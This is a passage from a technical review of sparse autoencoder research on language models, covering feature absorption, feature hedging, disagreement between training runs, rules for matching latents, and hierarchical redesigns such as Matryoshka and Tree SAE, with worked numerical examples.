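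Both kinds of gap depend on a difference between the encoder and the dictionary. The parent latent has the right direction in the dictionary, but its encoder excludes the child. When the researchers forced each latent to use the same direction in both places, the toy autoencoders recovered every feature, as long as they had enough latents. In the discussion under *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, one participant suggested that the difference Bricken and colleagues had found between encoder weights and dictionary directions could be a sign of absorption.

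Tied autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B still had similar problems. *Broken Latents* offers the explanation that a language model probably has more features than the autoencoder has latents, and tests it using twenty perpendicular features and a tied autoencoder with five latents. When the features were independent, the latents cleanly represented the five that mattered most for reconstruction. The paper then made a weaker feature the parent of two of those five. Each child's latent absorbed part of the parent's direction. It also took on a negative component of the other child's direction, because the two latents would otherwise have added too much of the parent when both children were present.

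An even narrower autoencoder, with a single latent, didn't isolate the parent either. Both the tied and untied versions learned a mixture of the parent and its two children, which gives a smaller average error because the children are often present when the parent is. This isn't absorption in the original sense, since the latent still fires on the children. But it weakens an idea behind some later redesigns of the autoencoder, that a narrow dictionary learns clean versions of general concepts. According to the paper, the problem may be milder if the parent usually occurs without any particular child, and toy results are not proofs.

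### When a family direction replaces its members

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold at which they say absorption starts to give a lower training loss. They use "absorption" differently from Chanin and colleagues. In *HiPACE*, it means that one shared direction for a family such as fruit replaces the separate directions for apple, banana and pear. The specific concepts disappear, whereas in the "short" example the general latent has a gap.

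The model has a parent direction v and gives each child i the direction v + αrᵢ. The vectors v and rᵢ all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and α sets how far each child's direction is from v. If k children are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, which is kv plus the αrᵢ term for each of those children. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ for each active latent.

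One way to describe the input is to use a latent for each child. The reconstruction is exact and k latents are active, so the loss is λk. The other way is to use a single latent for v at activation k. This costs λ for one latent but leaves out all the individual parts, each of which adds α² to the squared error. The loss is then α²k + λ. The single latent is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, which gives the boundary

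λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two children present, 0.375 with three, and approaches 0.25 as the number grows. Separate child latents give a lower loss below the boundary, and the family latent does above it. With only one child present there is no boundary, because both descriptions use one latent and the child's own latent has no error.

In that last case, "short" is a single child present with its parent. The latent that absorbs the S direction points along a mixture of parent and child, as the child directions in *HiPACE* do. What Chanin and colleagues call absorption therefore resembles what Zhang and colleagues call child coding, which they treat as the alternative to absorption. Zhang and colleagues say in an appendix that their theorem doesn't predict the gaps found with first letters.

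The theorem also compares only two descriptions. A latent for a particular pair of children would reproduce that pair exactly with a loss of λ, lower than either description gives, though a dictionary would need many such latents to cover every pair. Zhang and colleagues do consider combining a parent latent with latents for some of the individual children. They find that for a given number of active children such a mixture never has a lower loss than both of the theorem's descriptions, but that trained dictionaries may still contain one.

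They tested the boundary on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α². The penalty at which the family latent gave the lower loss on at least half of the relevant inputs was never more than 5.3 per cent from the prediction. This test calculated the losses of the two options on sampled inputs and involved no training, so it mainly checks that one typical value of k can stand in for the whole range. In a harder test, trained TopK autoencoders switched between the two options at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. All four failures had families of sixteen, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the individual parts.

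The first test on a real language model failed. Zhang and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small open model, and measured how often words in the same family, taken from the lexical database WordNet, shared the same most active latent. They had registered in advance a prediction that a higher boundary would mean less sharing, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the observed correlation was +0.41. Much of this came from family size, because a given share of a small family is more likely to have the same most active latent by chance. After they corrected for family size, the correlation was close to zero.

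They then developed another measure on 50 families. It compares how well the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction with how well they match its members' own directions. A higher boundary should make the match to the shared direction relatively weaker. With family size held constant, the correlations between the boundary and this measure were −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On families held out for a final test, they were −0.61 and −0.91. Groups of unrelated words did not reproduce these correlations.

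The final test makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of the first 50 families, but it is weaker evidence for the formula. Zhang and colleagues didn't know how many children were active in real text, so they used family size in place of k. Holding family size constant therefore leaves only α² to vary, and the factor k/(k − 1) is essentially untested. They also defined the family direction differently at the two layers, and at layer 11 the definition from layer 6 did no better than random groups. When they added a family's direction to the model's activations at layer 6, the model's preference for the family's name rose by 0.052. Adding a member's direction raised it by the same amount, so the intervention can't distinguish a parent direction from the directions of its children.

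## Different sizes and repeated runs give different features, 2025 to 2026

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but they can compare dictionaries with one another. If autoencoders of different widths, or from different training runs, all found the same latents, that would be some evidence that those latents belong to the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (it contains every feature needed) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries, and atomicity by decomposing the latents' directions. The main evidence on uniqueness comes from researchers who trained the same autoencoder several times from different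 random starts.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. An autoencoder's reconstruction is the sum of its latents' contributions, so they could take one latent from a wide autoencoder and add its contribution to a narrow autoencoder's reconstruction, a method they call stitching. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow autoencoder lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow autoencoder already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

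Suppose the activation for a poodle has strength 2 along the "dog" direction, and the narrow dictionary reconstructs 1.8 of it. Adding a "poodle" latent that contributes another 2 along the same direction raises the squared error from 0.04 to 3.24.

Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by their highest cosine similarity with any direction in the narrow dictionary. In GPT-2, latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. For two Gemma Scope autoencoders, the best cut-off was 0.4.

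By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary were novel compared with the narrowest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the narrowest dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On tokens where this latent fires, the narrowest dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents to the narrowest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 per cent, which closed about half the gap between the two dictionaries.

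Reconstruction latents have to replace existing latents instead of being added to them. Leask and colleagues grouped latents from the two dictionaries whose directions were similar enough, then replaced the narrow-dictionary latents in each group with the wide-dictionary ones. These swaps reduced L0 on average, because the wider dictionary describes the same information with fewer active latents. Some groups showed ordinary splitting. In others, a single wide-dictionary latent was close to several narrow-dictionary latents, as expected from composition.

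A narrow dictionary therefore summarizes a wide one coarsely and also leaves some features out. Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete but not that it is complete, because a wider dictionary might contain more novel latents. Shi and colleagues also point out that the method imposes a cut-off on a continuous range of similarities. The exact number of novel latents depends on where that cut-off is set.

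### Decomposing the latents' directions

To test atomicity, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, rather than on activations. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions.

Many of the decompositions make sense. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. To check whether such examples were typical, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five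 options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, where random guessing would be right for 20 per cent.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an autoencoder and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in wide dictionaries are often combinations of latents from narrower ones. On this view, no width gives a canonical set, because narrow dictionaries miss some features and many latents in wide ones can be split further.

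The first-letter components in these examples look like absorption, because the "short" latent's direction also contained some of the direction for its first letter. Leask and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The evidence against atomicity is weaker than the evidence against completeness. Nearly half of the variance in the directions remains unexplained, so the Einstein latent might have a substantial part that it doesn't share with other latents. We would also expect shared components if the network had a dedicated Einstein feature and gave similar features similar directions. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment rebuilds directions without testing activations or interventions. It therefore shows that the latents' directions have common parts, but not whether the network represents Einstein as one feature or several.

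Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, they used the activity of a single latent to detect known properties of text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review. The best width varied between datasets.

### Training again from a different start

Leask and colleagues also compared two autoencoders of the same width trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. They found that 94 per cent of the latents in one matched a direction in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had already reported that training was robust to the seed, based on comparisons of two seeds. Autoencoders of the same width therefore seemed to learn nearly the same features whatever the seed.

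Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights.

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the dictionary directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

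Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one run. With nine runs on Pythia-160m, about 35 per cent of a typical run's latents had no counterpart in any other run. Many of these were hard to interpret, but some had clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run of the same width finds.

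Agreement fell as the dictionary became wider or k became larger, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose infer that absorption isn't the main cause of the disagreement, since absorption becomes more common at lower k and with longer training, the same conditions that raised agreement. Their explanation is that the loss has many local minima (solutions that no small change to the weights improves), and different starting weights can lead training to different minima.

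In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, varying only the starting weights, to measure how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other 95 autoencoders. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

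| Comparison | Model and width | Rule for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 3,072 | Closest direction, cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Closest direction, cosine at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m, 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and direction, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and direction, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |

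The share falls as width rises, but the rows also differ in model, layer and matching rule, and Leask and colleagues used an L1 penalty. The choice between one-to-one pairing and taking the closest latent probably explains little of the difference, because Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same results with either method, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents to allow for how rarely those fire. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings in 39 per cent of cases for unstable latents, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

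Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same information. They tested this on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. Many sets of directions can describe activity within a plane, and the sparsest description need not use the original 20. In repeated runs, latents for the other 80 features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

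In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs spanned roughly the same part of activation space. That part was much larger than a plane, using about 60 per cent of the available dimensions as measured by effective rank, compared with 80 per cent for the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that the artificial data show only how instability can arise, and that some unstable latents may have another cause.

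A control experiment supports treating a latent's reappearance across runs as evidence about the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still received high-scoring descriptions. A stable latent may still be a composition of features, because every run has the same incentive to combine them.

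### Attempts to make runs agree

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes requiring each latent's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Ordinary autoencoders have no such restriction, and in vision models, small changes to the training data had led them to learn different dictionaries. The paper reports that the dictionaries agreed more with the restriction in place.

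Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute that agreement to how training starts. The archetypal method clusters the activations and uses the cluster centres as the initial dictionary. The clustering gives the same centres each time, so two runs start with identical dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, which is convergence from different starting points. Two runs can be stable just because neither moved far from their shared starting point.

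Brzozowski and Chung tested stabilization on Pythia-160m by starting each run from its own random dictionary. They measured the distance between two runs as one minus the cosine similarity between each direction and the closest one in the other run, averaged over the dictionary. After 50 million tokens, this distance was about 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders and about 0.35 for archetypal ones. When the archetypal runs shared a starting dictionary, as is usual, the distance was zero throughout. The archetypal restriction therefore slowed convergence in this setting, though Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether it has other benefits.

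They also found that cosine similarity can make distinct directions look alike, because activations often have a large average component that the cluster centres share. In Pythia-160m, the average cosine similarity between pairs of different centres was 0.36, and it fell to almost zero once the average activation was subtracted.

Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every autoencoder in the collection began from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why other researchers had found good matches between autoencoders trained on different layers.

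Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure agreement routinely, and that the right design can make agreement high. They report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This score is an average similarity between matched latents, so it can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7.

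Paulo and Belrose found more consistent features with an L1 penalty than with TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse in the settings they chose. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of this disagreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 gave better agreement between runs than TopK but worse reconstruction. Their L1 autoencoder had 62 active latents on average, and 81 per cent of its latents were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable. It explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK with 64 active latents.

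In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, longer training reduced the unstable share of TopK latents, but the share levelled off at about 8 per cent after ten billion tokens. They therefore also pooled the directions from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and trained briefly from there. The result reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and contained far fewer unstable latents. But the method selects latents that already recur across runs, so it doesn't make independent runs converge. Further training also made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can help reconstruction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) instead changes the TopK design, guided by theory about when a dictionary is unique.

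### What counts as the same latent

All of these figures depend on a rule for deciding when two latents match. Most of the rules compare directions, but researchers usually interpret a latent from the inputs on which it fires, and they use it by changing the model's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures of similarity:

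- **Direction:** the cosine similarity between the two dictionary directions.
- **Activation:** the average product of the two latents' activations, scaled so that it is 1 if they always fire in proportion and 0 if they never fire together.
- **Effect:** the similarity between the changes in the model's output when each latent is set to zero. It is −1 if the changes are exactly opposite.

They prove that the direction similarity of two latents does not limit their activation similarity, or vice versa. For example, two latents can have a direction similarity of 1 but an activation similarity of 0 if they share a direction and one fires only when a feature is weak, the other only when it is strong. Two perpendicular features that always occur together at equal strength can have separate latents with a direction similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

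Absorption can produce a similar conflict between two runs. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs contain a labrador and 20 per cent contain a dog of another breed. The network represents "dog" and "labrador" by perpendicular unit vectors, so a labrador's activation is dog + labrador. The first run learns one latent for each direction. The second run shows full absorption, so its "dog" latent stays at zero on labradors and its "labrador" latent has the direction (dog + labrador)/√2. Both runs reconstruct every input exactly.

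Suppose also that the rest of the network scores "poodle" as a possible next word. The dog direction raises the score by 2 and the labrador direction lowers it by 1, so a labrador raises it by 1 overall. Removing the first run's "labrador" latent takes away only the labrador direction, so the score rises by 1, while removing the second run's takes away both directions, so the score falls by 1.

| Pair of latents | Direction | Activation | Effect on the "poodle" score |
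|---|---|---|---|
| The two "dog" latents | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| The two "labrador" latents | 0.71 | 1 | −1 |

The two "labrador" latents fire on exactly the same inputs, so anyone describing them from those inputs would give them the same name, but removing them has opposite effects. Paulo and Belrose's rule would count both pairs as shared, because the encoder weights also pass the threshold, with cosine similarities of 0.71 for "dog" and 1 for "labrador". Two dictionaries can therefore have a high share of matched latents and still divide up parents and children differently.

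Suvorikova and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no matches with fractions. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, then use optimal transport to distribute that weight among the most similar latents in the other dictionary. In an idealized model of absorption, the fraction of the parent latent's weight that goes to the child latent equals the fraction absorbed. In the example, that would be 20 per cent of the "dog" latent's weight.

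The fractions can differ depending on which latent is the starting point. In two autoencoders for a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of latents that both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, 98.75 per cent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the second's weight. The fractions also depend on the text, because a latent's activity varies with the topic. A large fraction doesn't show that two latents have the same effect on the output.

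*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether similar latents from different runs have similar effects in networks that process images. Li matched the latents by direction, removed each one separately and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and width, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

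Li also looked for a cheaper way to predict which pairs would pass. A rule based only on directions and encoder weights was wrong for at most 3.4 per cent of pairs in any setting, but it required a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 between directions, far above the usual 0.7. Li's formula for the difference between two latents' contributions at the layer where they are removed helps to explain why:

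error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the direction similarity, ρ is the activation similarity and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even when the two latents fire on the same inputs and r takes the value that minimizes the error. That is about twice Li's output limit of 0.25.

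## Autoencoders redesigned to keep parents and children, 2025 to 2026

The usual sparsity penalty favours a "dog" latent that stays at zero on labradors. Since 2025, several groups have changed the autoencoder or its loss so that training favours separate latents for parent and child. Some build on evidence that language models arrange general and specific concepts in a regular geometric pattern, which ordinary autoencoders don't use.

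### How a model may arrange a hierarchy

Park, Choe and colleagues described this pattern in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). A model represents a concept such as "dog" in two ways, as Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, summarize the finding. One direction tracks whether a dog is present at all. A separate subspace with few dimensions holds the differences between breeds, with each breed at one corner of a solid shape. The vector for a corgi is then a sum:

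corgi = dog + (corgi given dog)

The term in brackets distinguishes corgis from dogs in general. It is perpendicular to the "dog" direction, so changing the breed doesn't change the reading along that direction. The labrador example has the same form.

Park and colleagues found this pattern in the unembedding layer, the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token, but most autoencoders work on earlier layers. Their method also only handles single-token concepts, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't test whether a model places Babe Ruth under baseball players.

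*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy to how often words appear near one another in text. In word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, the main directions of variation separate the broad branches of a WordNet tree first and the finer branches later. The paper finds the same pattern in language models and concludes that the hierarchy is real but its directions need not be exactly perpendicular. If so, a design that relies on parent and child directions being perpendicular may fit real activations only roughly.

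An ordinary dictionary is a flat list of latents that doesn't record which is the parent of which. Its sparsity penalty treats a "labrador" latent that adds detail to "dog" like any unrelated latent. Perpendicular directions allow a labrador to be described in two parts, but they don't make the loss lower for that description than for a single merged latent.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add such a reason by training several nested dictionaries at once, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefixes, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The encoder runs once. Each prefix then has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and training minimizes the total error:

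loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the shortest prefix and x̂ₙ the one from the whole dictionary. The full loss also has a small term that revives dead latents. In the experiments on Gemma-2-2B, batch TopK keeps the code sparse.

The earliest latents contribute to every reconstruction, so they reduce the loss most if they cover something common. This discourages absorption. Suppose the shortest prefix contains only the "dog" latent, and the "labrador" latent comes next. If the "dog" latent fires on a labrador, the prefix reconstructs the dog part and misses the labrador part, leaving a squared error of 1. If the "labrador" latent has absorbed the dog part, the prefix reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the labrador exactly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every labrador, but reduces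 the L1 penalty by only about 0.06 when λ = 0.1.

Very slight absorption can still lower the total loss. If the "dog" latent fires at 1 − δ on labradors, the error rises by δ², but the penalty falls by about λδ. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when δ is about 0.05.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on 20-dimensional artificial activations built from a tree of features in which a child occurs only with its parent. An ordinary autoencoder with one latent per feature showed absorption. The Matryoshka autoencoder's parent latents kept firing when their children were present, and its directions matched the true features with only small overlaps.

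Bussmann and colleagues also trained ordinary autoencoders of increasing width on a small language model trained on children's stories. One latent in the 300-latent autoencoder fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, but the corresponding latent in the 1,000-latent autoencoder no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. They report less absorption with Matryoshka training on both this model and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, as the dictionary grew, Matryoshka autoencoders often performed as well or better on tasks such as detecting or erasing a concept, while other designs got worse. Matryoshka training took somewhat longer, and reconstruction was slightly worse.

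The protection depends on where latents fall in the order. If a parent and its child are both in the shortest prefix, every prefix contains both, and the nested loss does nothing to keep them separate. Bussmann and colleagues sometimes draw new prefix lengths at random for each training step, so the same two latents are less likely to always be grouped together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across runs or sparsity levels.

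### Feature hedging in short prefixes

Each short prefix is itself a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to what Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they find that when an autoencoder has fewer latents than the data has features, it mixes parts of correlated features together. This mixing comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty, and it gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower. The single-latent autoencoder that learned a blend of a parent and two children is an extreme example.

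The labrador example shows how a nested loss can introduce hedging. Suppose again that 5 per cent of inputs contain a labrador and 20 per cent another dog, and ignore the sparsity penalty. An ordinary autoencoder with two latents reaches zero error with pure "dog" and "labrador" directions. A nested autoencoder's loss also includes the error of the one-latent prefix, which omits the labrador component of every labrador input. This adds 0.05 to the average loss over all inputs.

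Tilting the "dog" latent towards "labrador" lowers this error on labradors and adds a smaller one on other dogs. The best tilt is about 7 degrees, which gives the direction 0.99 dog + 0.12 labrador and lowers the total error from 0.05 to 0.044. A general latent can therefore fire on all its cases and still point partly towards its common children. Adding that direction to the model's activations to make it write about dogs would also add some of the labrador direction.

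Lengthening the shortest prefix would reduce hedging, but it would put more parents and children in the same prefix, where absorption can return. Chanin and colleagues used their analysis of hedging to design an improved Matryoshka variant. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons sparse autoencoders do worse than classifiers trained on labels.

### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the encoder's single pass with matching pursuit (Mallat and Zhang, 1993). At each step, matching pursuit compares the residual, the part of the activation not yet explained, with every direction in the dictionary. It picks the latent whose direction matches best, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats with what is left.

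In the earlier example with directions for Arabic script, DNA sequences and chess notation, the single-pass encoder missed the DNA feature in the activation (1.5, 0.87). Matching pursuit first picks Arabic at 1.5, which leaves (0, 0.87). DNA now matches best, at 0.75. Two more steps add 0.375 to Arabic and about 0.19 to DNA, bringing the totals closer to the true strengths of 2 and 1. Each step reduces the squared error by three quarters.

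After every step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just picked. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this property to explain why the error fell steadily as more latents were allowed in tests on DINOv2, a vision model. With ordinary ReLU autoencoders, allowing more active latents after training eventually stopped helping. The property also fits the geometry that Park and colleagues describe, in which the differences between breeds are perpendicular to "dog". Once the procedure has picked "dog", the rest of a labrador's activation is also perpendicular to "dog".

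Matching pursuit can still choose a merged latent over separate parent and child latents. If a dictionary contains "dog", "labrador" and a merged direction (dog + labrador)/√2, an activation of dog + labrador scores 1 with each of the separate latents and 1.41 with the merged one. Matching pursuit picks the merged latent, the residual drops to zero, and the "dog" latent never fires. Like TopK, a limit on the number of steps favors dictionaries that contain such merged latents.

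*Tree SAE* compared matching pursuit with other designs on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of about 24,000 latents. Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best, but it did clearly worse than TopK on splitting and absorption. Its latents' directions were more similar to one another than TopK's, and automatic descriptions predicted their activity less well. The method may still have an advantage on suitable data. *Tree SAE* reports that in the original work, matching pursuit recovered a toy hierarchy with correlations within and between levels, while ordinary and Matryoshka autoencoders couldn't fully reconstruct the inputs.

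### Explicit parents and children

A Matryoshka dictionary puts broad latents before narrow ones but doesn't specify which broad latent is the parent of each narrow one, such as "dog" for "labrador". Muchane and colleagues build these parent-child links into the autoencoder. Its top level is a TopK autoencoder that keeps the 32 strongest latents on each input. Each top-level latent has its own small autoencoder, with 16 or 64 sublatents, that runs only when that latent is active.

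For a corgi, the "dog" latent fires and contributes its direction. A matrix then maps the activation into a four- or eight-dimensional space specific to "dog". The small autoencoder in that space keeps only its strongest sublatent, and another matrix maps the result back to the full space. The reconstruction is the sum of this result and the "dog" latent's contribution, as in the formula for "corgi". Group-based autoencoders also treat several latents as a unit, but for features that need more than one dimension.

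The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the top level alone. Without the top-level error, a top-level latent might only switch on its sublatents and represent nothing itself. Two further terms discourage redundant top-level latents and keep activations sparse, though Muchane and colleagues don't consider either crucial.

They trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents. One version with 64 sublatents per parent matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times as much computation. The design needs less computation because it runs only the small autoencoders of active parents.

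Comparing the autoencoders at equal top-level size gives the new design an advantage, because 32 active parents with one sublatent each allow up to 64 latents to contribute to a reconstruction, compared with 32 in the TopK autoencoder. The sublatents also make the dictionary many times larger. The results therefore show that gated sublatents add capacity efficiently, but not that they reconstruct better at equal L0.

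Muchane and colleagues' autoencoder showed less absorption on the first-letter task than the standard autoencoder, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, about half of the 16 latents in the two lists (8.4 on average) appeared in only one list, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder. The new design therefore duplicated fewer latents across languages.

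The learned groups often make sense. A latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, and one for marriage has sublatents for weddings, engagement and divorce. But a divorce isn't a kind of marriage, so some of these groups divide a topic into related parts rather than a parent concept into special cases. Muchane and colleagues also found some low-level latents hard to interpret.

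The gate can't rule out absorption between top-level latents. If "short" has a top-level latent, that latent can still absorb the "starts with S" feature. Allowing only one active sublatent per parent also works better for breeds than for categories that overlap. A dog can be both a labrador and a puppy, but only one of those two sublatents can be active under "dog".

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, tried a similar gated autoencoder where they knew the hierarchy in advance. They applied it to the internal representations of an image classifier that had learned only top-level labels, and looked for ingredients such as apples and variants such as red apples. A new classifier trained on the concepts they found scored 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are averages over only the concepts that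 matched a known category well enough, so they don't count what the autoencoder missed.

### False parents in *Tree SAE*

Researchers usually identify parent and child latents by activation coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires. A real parent should have coverage close to 1, but *Tree SAE* shows that unrelated latents can also have coverage that high.

In one of its examples, a latent fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", and three other latents almost never fire without it. Two of them are for narrower cases of time, including one for Monday, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent happens to be weakly active. Another latent, with no clear meaning, has perfect coverage of many specific latents simply because it fires on about 20 per cent of all tokens. The paper also finds false pairs in TopK and Matryoshka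 dictionaries.

*Tree SAE* therefore adds a reconstruction condition. It trains a linear probe to detect inputs that activate the child latent and treats the probe's direction as the child's true concept. The parent's and child's dictionary directions must both have high cosine similarity with the probe's direction, and the pair's score is the lower of the two similarities. The time latent scores high when paired with "Monday" and low when paired with the political latent.

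The new condition isn't enough by itself either. The Monday probe was more similar to a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", than to the time latent. Coverage rules out the prefix latent as a parent, because that latent doesn't fire across the range of cases in which "Monday" does.

The autoencoder in *Tree SAE* has two or four layers of latents. Each latent either has one parent in an earlier layer or sits directly under the root. A latent's activation is set to zero whenever its parent is inactive, which guarantees coverage. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka autoencoder, and this is supposed to bring the parent's direction closer to the child's concept.

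A short calculation shows that this closeness has a price. On the child's inputs, let Sₚ and S_c be the cosine similarities of the parent's and child's directions with the child's concept, and assume that the two directions are perpendicular. If both latents fire at their best strengths, the two errors add up to

(1 − Sₚ²) + (1 − Sₚ² − S_c²)

An ordinary loss contains only the second bracket, which is zero even when Sₚ = 0 and S_c = 1, so the parent can be unrelated to the child. The first bracket penalizes that solution. But on these inputs alone, the total is lowest when Sₚ = 1, which means the parent has become a latent for the child. Only the parent's other inputs prevent this. The same effect causes the 7-degree tilt in the labrador example, so a nested loss makes parents relevant to their children through the mechanism that produces hedging.

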